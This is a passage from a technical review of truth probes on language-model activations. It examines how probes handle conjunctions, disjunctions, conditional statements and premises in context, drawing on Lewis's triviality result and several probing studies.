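If every output is 0 or 1, multiplication matches the truth tables, so the proposed losses rule out the same labellings as the coherence losses for "and" and "or". The proposed losses also fail to exclude the probe that reads only logical form, since 0.5 for each part, 0.25 for "and" and 0.75 for "or" satisfy both formulas exactly. Replacing the products with the bounds and the sum rule would therefore still rule out the same labellings when outputs are 0 or 1, and would stop penalising correct credences on uncertain statements.

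### Probes trained with labels

Most other evidence comes from supervised probes and uses cleaner sentences. Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of statements about cities, beginning conjunctions with "It is the case both that" and disjunctions with "It is the case either that". Bürger and colleagues built similar datasets for all six of their topics, and Bao and colleagues reused them with small changes. Poulis and colleagues tested conjunctions but not disjunctions.

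| Study | Model | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | None (PCA plots) | Their simple and compound sets | True and false statements separate along the two directions of greatest variation |
| Bürger and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, layer 12 | Affirmative and negated statements | "and" and "or", six topics | TTPD more accurate than logistic regression and CCS |
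| Bao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | Affirmative and negated statements | "and" and "or", six topics | AUROC above 0.5 on every topic, lower for "or" on three |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, early to middle layers | "and" statements about cities | Held-out statements of the same kind | AUROC almost 1 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | Equations with one operation | Affirmative, negated and "and" statements about cities | Average AUROC 0.96 |

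Marks and Tegmark also tested probes trained on simple statements, including CCS probes, on their compounds. In the table, only the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on conjunctions had compounds in its training data. Some of the other probes could still benefit from familiar clauses, because Bao and colleagues' training data covered every fact in their compounds, and Bürger and colleagues built their compounds from the same six topics that they used for training.

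The training data for the probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" included neither cities nor the word "and", yet the probe separated true conjunctions about cities from false ones with an average AUROC of 0.96. The average rose to about 1 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct. This is the best evidence in the table that a model represents the truth of conjunctions along a direction it also uses for simpler claims.

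Bürger and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by changing the training data. Adding negated statements to affirmative ones helped the learned direction separate true compounds from false ones, and then adding the compounds themselves helped only slightly more. After they removed both of their truth directions from the activations, a new direction trained on simple statements about cities failed on other topics, but one trained with conjunctions included still worked on compounds about other topics. So compounds seem to have some truth-related structure of their own, although it accounts for little of the variation.

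For an unsupervised search, it also matters how prominent truth is. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation at layer 25 lay along each probe's direction, and how much lay along the largest direction at right angles to it:

| Statements | Along the truth direction | Along the largest other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 17% | 29% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29% | 18% |
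| "Exactly 2 of the following" five cities | 1% | 43% |

Truth was more prominent in the conjunctions than in the simple facts. This should help CCS, which tends to find directions with a lot of variation, at least on sentences as uniform as these.

The last row covers claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Even a probe trained on such claims reached an AUROC of only about 0.82, and most of the decline appeared when the list grew from two cities to three. The "exactly one" sentences suggested earlier as a guard against memorisation are of the same kind. Their lists would have to stay short, because a model of this size may not represent clearly enough whether a sentence with a longer list is true.

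### How much the sentence gives away

Marks and Tegmark chose clauses so that half of the conjunctions and half of the disjunctions are true. Each clause is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, in conjunctions and about 0.29 in disjunctions. If each clause were instead true half the time, independently of the other, 25% of conjunctions and 75% of disjunctions would be true, and a probe that detected only the connective could classify 75% of the statements correctly.

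*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well classifiers could predict truth from the words of a sentence, without activations or world knowledge. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, their accuracy was close to 50%. Wording mattered much more in one of the transfers between simple statements. Classifiers trained on "larger than" sentences got none of the "smaller than" ones right, and the probe on LLaMA-2-13B got only 7% right, hardly better than the classifiers that used wording alone.

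Even when the labels are balanced, a probe can score well by detecting whether individual clauses are true, without combining them logically. A probe that detects only whether the first clause is true would correctly classify all of Marks and Tegmark's true conjunctions (50% of the set) and the false ones whose first clause is false (another 29%). Its accuracy would be 79% and its AUROC 0.79. The same calculation gives 79% for their disjunctions. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, a threshold that a probe using only one clause would easily pass.

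Most of Bürger and colleagues' disjunctions instead name one subject and offer two options for it, such as Azerbaijan or Russia as the location of the city of Korla. At most one option is right, and their order is random. A probe that checked only the last option would be 75% accurate.

A probe that counts true clauses would do even better. A conjunction is true when both of its clauses are true, and a disjunction is true when at least one is, so the count ranks the sentences perfectly within each set, for an AUROC of 1. It can also give perfect accuracy if a researcher subtracts each dataset's mean, as Marks and Tegmark do. The average count is 1.41 for the conjunctions and 0.59 for the disjunctions, so the true sentences are exactly those above average in each set.

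A perfect score on each set separately is therefore possible even if the model hasn't distinguished "and" from "or". To rule this out, a researcher could put both connectives in one test set and apply a single threshold. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Norway" should then score below the threshold, and the same sentence with "or" should score above it. Bürger and colleagues' TTPD comes closer to this test because it applies one trained classifier to every kind of sentence.

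### Why "or" is harder

Disjunctions gave the worst results in the CCS study and on three of Bao and colleagues' six topics. The CCS study suggests that its items mixed two meanings of "or". If both parts are true, "A or B" is true under the inclusive meaning and false under the exclusive one.

This could account for some of the decline. If each answer in a random pair is correct half the time, both are correct in a third of the pairs that have at least one correct answer. Those pairs make up a sixth of a balanced set. If a probe with 75% accuracy treated "or" as exclusive, its accuracy on them would fall to 25%, and its overall accuracy would fall to about 67%. The observed accuracy on Llama 3 was lower, between 58% and 61%.

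An exclusive reading of "or" can't explain Bao and colleagues' results. The three topics with weaker results on disjunctions were animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Disjunctions on those topics have at most one true part, so the inclusive and exclusive readings give the same answer. They therefore always contain a false clause, even when the whole sentence is true, whereas a true conjunction contains none. A probe that is sensitive to any falsehood in the sentence would score true disjunctions too low.

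Half of the sentences in each set were true, so unbalanced base rates don't explain the weak results either. They would become a problem in an experiment with coherence losses, which needs A, B and "A and B" together. Each of the three can be true half the time only if A and B always have the same truth value, and then the conjunction adds no information. If A and B are independent and balanced, only a quarter of the conjunctions are true.

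The last token may be a poor place to probe for a statement's truth. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the two smaller LLaMA-2 models stored information about a whole statement at the full stop, but the 70B model did so only for statements about cities, not for those about Spanish words. If a statement has two clauses, the last token might also reflect the second clause more than the first. Researchers could check this by comparing conjunctions where only the first clause is false with those where only the second is. Which token comes last seems to matter less than the surrounding prompt. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the final colon in one of their prompts with a full stop, the truth directions stayed much the same in the layers where truth was readable.

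A model may also need more layers to process a compound statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than simple statements do. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on 14 other sets, including conjunctions, disjunctions and more varied facts. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers deeper than on the simple sentences. On Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of TTPD levelled off from layer 21, while that of logistic regression fluctuated. The varied facts could have caused part of the shift to deeper layers, but the shift suggests that layer 12, which Bao and colleagues used, may be slightly too early for probing disjunctions.

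In the CCS study, the choice of layer probably wasn't the main problem. Logistic regression on the same activations was 97% accurate for both "and" and "or", so the activations contained information that separates correct items from incorrect ones. But a supervised probe can use labels to combine many weak clues, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model had computed the truth of each compound as a single feature.

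For "and" on Llama 2, CCS probably found a feature other than truth, since a better direction existed for the same items. For "or" on Llama 3, the evidence is less clear. No CCS probe found a good direction, and the one that worked moderately well on single answers hardly worked on "or". Either that direction didn't represent truth, which its 76% accuracy makes plausible, or Llama 3 represents the truth of disjunctions along a different direction. If no single direction works for both simple statements and "or", a disjunction loss would penalise a probe that had correctly found truth in the simple statements, so conjunctions look like the safer place to start.

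### Accuracy and coherence are different measurements

Accuracy compares a probe's outputs with the facts, while coherence compares its outputs with each other. Suppose A and B are both true, and consider two probes:

| Outputs for A, B and "A and B" | Correct verdicts | Coherent range for "A and B" | Loss from the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 | 0 of 3 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |

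The first probe classifies every statement correctly but assigns the conjunction a higher probability than either of its parts. The second probe's probabilities are coherent, but it classifies every statement incorrectly.

An accurate probe is sure to be nearly coherent only if it is also confident. If every output is within 0.1 of the correct label, no conjunction can break its bounds by more than 0.1. So a coherence check can add the most where a probe is unsure or mistaken, which is also where labels are least likely to be available.

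AUROC is even less informative about coherence than accuracy, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives 0.9 to every true simple statement, 0.4 to every true conjunction and 0.1 to everything false has an AUROC of 1 on both simple statements and conjunctions. But if two statements each have a credence of 0.9, their conjunction must have a credence of at least 0.8, so every true conjunction falls 0.4 below the lower bound. Bürger and colleagues found a similar problem on simple statements. True and false statements about cities separated perfectly along their general truth direction, but their classifier still misclassified about 200 of them, nearly all false, because a threshold learned on other topics was in the wrong place.

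CCS achieved 75% accuracy on both simple statements and conjunctions on Llama 3, but these accuracies don't determine how often its verdicts are coherent. If the errors are independent, the three verdicts on A, B and "A and B" fit the truth table in 53% of cases when A and B are both true, and in 72% when both are false. If the errors come from a consistent but mistaken viewpoint, the verdicts always fit.

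Marks and Tegmark, Bürger et al., Bao et al., and Poulis et al. report accuracy or AUROC on compound statements. None compared a probe's output for a compound with its outputs for the parts, although this would need no labels and only the activations they already had. Paleka et al. measured coherence for "and" and "or", but in language models' stated forecasts. Sadiekh et al. measured coherence in probes, but only for negated and opposing statements.

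The CCS study came closest to testing whether a probe's credence in a compound fits its credences in the parts, but it measured only how many questions two different probes both got right. It counted a question as "known" to a probe if the probe was right about every item based on it, and then calculated what share of the questions known to probes trained on single answers were also known to probes trained on compounds. For probes trained on "and", the share averaged 36% on Llama 2 and 78% on Llama 3. There were about two items of each kind per question, so a probe with 62% accuracy and independent errors would get both right 38% of the time, and one with 75% accuracy would do so 56% of the time. The overlap on Llama 2 is therefore about what accuracy alone would produce. The higher overlap on Llama 3 suggests that both kinds of training led to similar directions, although the figures varied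 widely between runs.

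## Conditional statements and premises given in context

Before adding "if" to a probe's constraints, a researcher has to decide what credence an "if" sentence should get. Take "If it rains, it will be windy", with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.42 in rain and wind together. There are at least three candidates:

| Reading | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | The credence that it won't rain without wind | 0.72 |
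| Conditional credence | The credence in wind, given rain | 0.6 |
| Premise in context | The probe's output for "it will be windy" when "it will rain" stands earlier in the prompt | Found only by measurement |

As a material conditional (the "if" of logic textbooks), "if it rains, it will be windy" is false only when it rains without wind. The credence in that is the credence in rain minus the credence in rain with wind, or 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28. The conditional means the same as "it won't rain or it will be windy", so the losses for "not" and "or" already cover it.

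The conditional credence, written $p(B \mid A)$, leaves out the dry cases and asks how likely wind is in the rest, which gives 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. The material conditional never gets a lower credence than this, and the gap between them is

$$\left(1 - p(A \land \neg B)\right) - p(B \mid A) = \left(1 - p(A)\right)\left(1 - p(B \mid A)\right).$$

In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. It disappears when $A$ is certain or when $B$ is certain given $A$, and it can be very large when $A$ is unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) describes a person who expects the Republicans to lose an election and also rejects "if they win, they will double income tax". Suppose her credence is 0.1 in a win and 0.05 in the tax rise given a win. The material conditional then has probability 0.905, so a probe that reported this value would show her as nearly sure of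 a claim she rejects.

The choice of contrast pairs can favour one reading of a conditional without any labels. If a researcher pairs "If it rains, it will be windy" with "If it rains, it won't be windy", the conditional credences are 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to one and give a consistency loss of zero. The credences in the material conditionals are 0.72 and 0.58, which sum to 1.3 and give a loss of 0.09. But a probe that ignored the "if" clause and reported only the credence in wind would also have a loss of zero.

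### Lewis's triviality result

The philosopher David Lewis proved in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976) that there is no way to interpret "if A then B" as a statement whose probability of being true equals $p(B \mid A)$ in general. A researcher who runs the probe on the "if" sentence therefore has no general justification for requiring its output, multiplied by $p(A)$, to equal $p(A \land B)$.

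The proof is short. Write $A \to C$ for the supposed statement. By the split rule, its probability is the sum of two parts, one where $C$ is true and one where it is false:

$$P(A \to C) = P(A \to C \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \to C \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C).$$

The first conditional probability is 1, because someone who has learned $C$ is certain of $C$ given $A$. The other is 0, because someone who has learned that $C$ is false gives $C$ no credence given $A$. That leaves $P(A \to C) = P(C)$, which does not depend on $A$. The argument applies whenever $A$ is compatible with both $C$ and its negation.

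For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even roll is 1/3, but the proof gives the conditional "if the roll is even, it is a six" a probability of 1/6, the same as the unconditional probability of a six. We could get 1/3 by counting the conditional as true when the roll is a five or a six. But if we then learn that the roll wasn't a six, the probability of a six given an even roll falls to 0, while the conditional is still true on a five and so has probability 1/5.

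The proof assumes that the "if" sentence is true or false in every possible case, like any other statement. It also assumes that the equation still holds for the credences someone has after learning whether $C$ is true. *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* identifies the two major assumptions as the equation itself and the rule that learning something means conditioning on it.

A later result by Alan Hájek avoids the assumption about learning. In the traffic light example, red, green and neither are equally likely. Given that a light is on, the probability that it is red is 1/2. But every statement about this light is true in zero, one, two or three of the possibilities, so its probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, never 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* reports that with any finite number of possibilities greater than two, there are more conditional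 probabilities than probabilities of statements.

One reply, from Ernest Adams, is that "if" sentences are not straightforwardly true or false, and that the conditional credence measures how acceptable they are. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, agreed that people assert conditionals in line with conditional credence, but denied that truth conditions could explain this.

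Robert Stalnaker's theory keeps truth conditions for conditionals. It counts a conditional as true if its second part holds in the possible situation most like the actual one among those where the "if" clause is true. The probability that a conditional is true can then differ from the conditional credence. Suppose 90 of 100 straws are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm, and we draw one at random. Consider "if it is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm". For a 10 cm straw, the most similar longer straw is the 11 cm one, so the conditional is true for 91 of the 100 straws and has probability 0.91. But only one of the ten straws longer than 10 cm is shorter than 15 cm, so the conditional credence is 0.1.

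Others restrict the equation: Bas van Fraassen, Vann McGee and Richard Bradley each built systems where it holds for simple conditionals and, to varying degrees, for conditionals inside other conditionals. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, defends the equation by arguing that Lewis relied on too strong an account of when rationality requires credences to satisfy a constraint.

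The dispute matters for probes because a truth probe is supposed to estimate the probability that a sentence is true. Khoo, in *Conditionals, indeterminacy, and triviality*, states the natural principle behind this, that a sentence's probability of being true is the probability of the proposition it expresses. If an "if" sentence expresses no proposition, or expresses the one Stalnaker assigns it, a perfect truth probe won't return the conditional credence.

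A researcher can still impose the equation on simple "if" sentences by treating it as a definition. But if the researcher also treats those sentences as ordinary statements and requires the equation to hold after the model has read new information, the losses reproduce Lewis's assumptions and can be fully satisfied only by ignoring the "if" clause. Labels don't avoid the problem. Most theories give the same label to "If Paris is in France, Rome is in Norway", but the label for "If Paris is in Spain, Rome is in Norway" depends on which theory the researcher chooses.

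### Probes on "given" sentences

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adopts a theory of conditionals with a third truth value. If the "if" clause is false, the conditional is neither true nor false, like a bet that is called off. Otherwise, it has the truth value of its second part.

They trained supervised probes on 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using sentences of the form "Given x, P." and labels from this theory. The statements were about cities, medical uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Some were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, and were labeled "neither". For each sentence, the probe returned probabilities for true, false and neither.

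In the weather example, an ideal probe of this kind would give "Given that it will rain, it will be windy" 0.42 for true, 0.28 for false and 0.30 for neither. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives the conditional credence, 0.6. Dies and colleagues' main estimate instead uses the raw probability of "true", because they want a shift from "true" to "neither" to count as a loss of support. When every statement is plainly true or false, that probability is the credence in the conjunction, so using it as $p(B \mid A)$ in a constraint would be a mistake.

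Dies and colleagues also tested whether the outputs for $P$, for $x$ and for "Given x, P" could all come from one coherent set of probabilities. For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs passed exactly. The exact test is strict. If $P$ has no chance of being "neither", the theory requires the conditional's probability of "neither" to equal the probability that $x$ is false, and three separate measurements will almost never match that precisely. But the adjustment needed to make a typical pair coherent was small, with a median across models of 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words.

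These distances are weaker evidence of the models' own coherence than they seem. The labels came from a truth table, so training already pushed the probes towards coherent answers, and confident, accurate answers are bound to be nearly coherent. The test also didn't use the probe's credence in "x and P". For statements that are plainly true or false, it only checks whether the conditional's probability of "true" could be the credence in a conjunction, which is much weaker than checking that it matches the measured credence in that conjunction.

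Dies and colleagues calculate their second estimate of conditional probability from conjunctions. They apply a probe to "x and P" to get a probability for each of the nine combinations of true, false and neither, then calculate the conditional probability from these. The two estimates ranked beliefs similarly in every setting but differed substantially in size. Changing "x and P" to "P and x" also changed the probabilities, which breaks the equivalence rule.

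Dies and colleagues wanted to measure how stable a model's beliefs are, meaning how often support for a statement stays above a threshold when the sentence begins with another statement that the model doesn't reject. They matched beliefs that had similar probabilities on their own, then had a simulated user dispute them. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the confidence interval excluded zero in only 11 of these. To measure stability, they paired each belief with every statement in the same subject that the model didn't reject, so most pairs must have been about different cities, drugs or words. Low stability may therefore partly measure how easily irrelevant text disturbs the probe.

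### A premise in the prompt

The remaining option avoids "if" sentences. A token's activation depends on everything before it, so a researcher can put $A$ in the prompt, follow it with $B$, and apply the probe to $B$. Write $p(B; A)$ for the output. If this measures the credence in $B$ given $A$, the probability axioms require

$$p(A \land B) = p(A)\,p(B; A), \qquad L_{\text{context}} = \left(p(A \land B) - p(A)\,p(B; A)\right)^2.$$

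If the credences are 0.7 in rain and 0.42 in both rain and wind, the probe's output for wind after "it will rain" should be 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. An output of 0.9 would give a loss of about 0.044. Unlike the product rule for independent statements, this constraint allows any correlation between rain and wind.

There is also a version without conjunctions, which probes may handle badly:

$$p(B) = p(A)\,p(B; A) + \left(1 - p(A)\right)p(B; \neg A).$$

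The credence in $B$ on its own must lie between the credence in $B$ given $A$ as a premise and the credence in $B$ given the denial of $A$. So if $A$ raises the credence in $B$, the denial of $A$ must lower it or leave it unchanged.

Neither rule determines the truth values of the simple statements, because every labelling with outputs of 0 and 1 that was possible before is still possible. If a labelling makes $A$ true, $B$ gets the same label after $A$ as on its own. If it makes $A$ false, both sides of the first equation are 0 whatever the probe returns for $B$ after $A$.

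A larger difficulty is that the constraint assumes the model treats the premise as supposed or learned, not just as something someone has said. Suppose it will be windy only if it rains, and a reader has credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in wind. The reader's credence in wind given rain is then 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. But if the reader sees the sentence "it will rain" and thinks it has an 80% chance of being true, they should give wind only 0.8 × 0.86, or about 0.69. The constraint would compare 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.48 with the credence of 0.6 in rain and wind together, and penalise the reader even though they made no mistake.

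### Affirmed, negated and irrelevant premises

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses two datasets to test how premises affect probes. In SNLI, the premise describes a picture that the model can't see. For example, the premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". In EntailmentBank, the premises are facts relevant to a school science question, and the hypothesis is a right or wrong answer to it.

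Schouten and colleagues labelled the premises in each prompt "correct" or "incorrect", then labelled the hypothesis "correct" or "incorrect" at the end. The two possible labels for the hypothesis formed the contrast pair. They compared five versions of the prompt: premises affirmed, premises negated, unrelated premises, premises with their letters replaced at random, and no premises. They trained probes on prompts with either no premises or affirmed ones, using Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. The probes were CCS, a more stable variant called contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), mass-mean probes and logistic regression.

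The premise effect is the change in the probe's output for the hypothesis when an affirmed premise comes first. One error score adds up effects in the wrong direction, such as a supporting premise that lowers the output. The other four don't need labels, and they are expressed as multiples of the premise effect:

- E1 is the change caused by random characters, which should be zero.
- E2 is the change caused by an unrelated premise, which should be about zero.
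- E3 is the change caused by a negated premise, counted only if it goes in the same direction as the premise effect. It should be zero if the model accepts what the prompt asserts.
- E4 is the difference between affirming and negating the premise. It should be zero if the model disregards the assertion and relies on its own view of the premise.

E3 and E4 can't both be zero, because their sum is never below one. Suppose affirming a premise raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9 and negating it gives 0.6. Then E3 is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and E4 is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Schouten and colleagues treat a sum of one as the best possible score, which isn't right for a model that coherently supposes each premise true or false. In the example where wind requires rain, such a model's output for wind would be 0.86 after "rain", 0 after "no rain" and 0.6 with no premise, so E3 is 0 and E4 is about 3.3.

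These are the results for CCS on Llama-2-7b, at the layer with the highest accuracy:

| Dataset | Premises in training | Accuracy | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 71% | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 91% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| SNLI | No | 70% | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| SNLI | Yes | 92% | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Probes trained without premises still responded to them, but an irrelevant premise moved the output about as much as a relevant one. Training with premises roughly halved those errors, yet random letters still had about half the effect of a real premise. The supervised probes had the same problem. With this much interference, a context loss would mostly fit the probe to the effects of having any text in the context.

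Results for negated premises differ sharply between the two datasets. For probes trained with premises on EntailmentBank, E3 is close to zero, so calling a supporting premise "incorrect" removed nearly all of its effect. On SNLI, the average output for entailed hypotheses was 0.87 after an affirmed description and 0.82 after a negated one. If calling a description "incorrect" means supposing it false, these outputs are incoherent, because a description and its denial can't both make the hypothesis more likely.

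On a more charitable interpretation, the model has learned that somebody proposed a description, which is different from learning that the description is false. A constraint that equated the two would penalise the model for interpreting the prompt sensibly. Someone who calls "Four children are playing in some water" an incorrect description may mean that there are three children, so the words still suggest a picture with children and water. The prompt without a premise contains no such hint.

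Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises. So when a premise is present, a researcher can't recover the credence in the hypothesis alone by choosing another layer. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning increased E4 relative to E3, which suggests that it made the model more likely to accept what the prompt asserts. That would bring $p(B; A)$ closer to a credence given $A$. More parameters didn't consistently help. For mass-mean probes trained on EntailmentBank without premises, E1 was 0.68 on the 7B model and 1.48 on the 13B model, although the larger model's probe was more accurate.

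Low error scores also didn't guarantee correct answers. A CCR probe trained on SNLI without premises had an accuracy of 12% at the layer of the 13B model with the best average rank on the error scores. The probe gave entailed hypotheses 0.28 on average and contradicted ones 0.71, so it responded to premises fairly consistently but in the wrong direction.

### Moving a premise along the truth direction

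A probe's outputs can be coherent even if the model doesn't use one statement's representation when it evaluates another. For example, the position of "The children are wet" along a truth direction could depend directly on the words "playing in some water" and not on the premise's own position along that direction.

Schouten and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations but not the text. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13b, they shifted the activations for the word "correct" after each EntailmentBank premise, and for the full stop after it, towards the false end of a probe's direction. The shift equalled the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then applied the same probe to the hypothesis.

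The output fell for entailed hypotheses and rose for contradicted ones, as it should if the model's credence in the premises had dropped. Marks and Tegmark had shown that shifting a statement's activations along such a direction changes whether the model labels that statement true or false. This experiment shows an effect on a different statement that follows from the shifted one, which is closer to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by a model using a representation as a belief. Shifts of the same size had a smaller effect along the logistic regression direction than along the mass-mean and CCR directions, so the result depends on the direction and not just on how much the activations change.

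The largest change was about ten percentage points. By comparison, affirming the premises in the text raised the average output for entailed hypotheses from 0.50 to 0.85 on the same model, using a CCR probe trained with premises. Schouten and colleagues therefore describe the direction as one cause among others. Much of a premise's influence probably reaches the hypothesis in other ways, such as through the words inside the premise, whose activations the intervention didn't shift.
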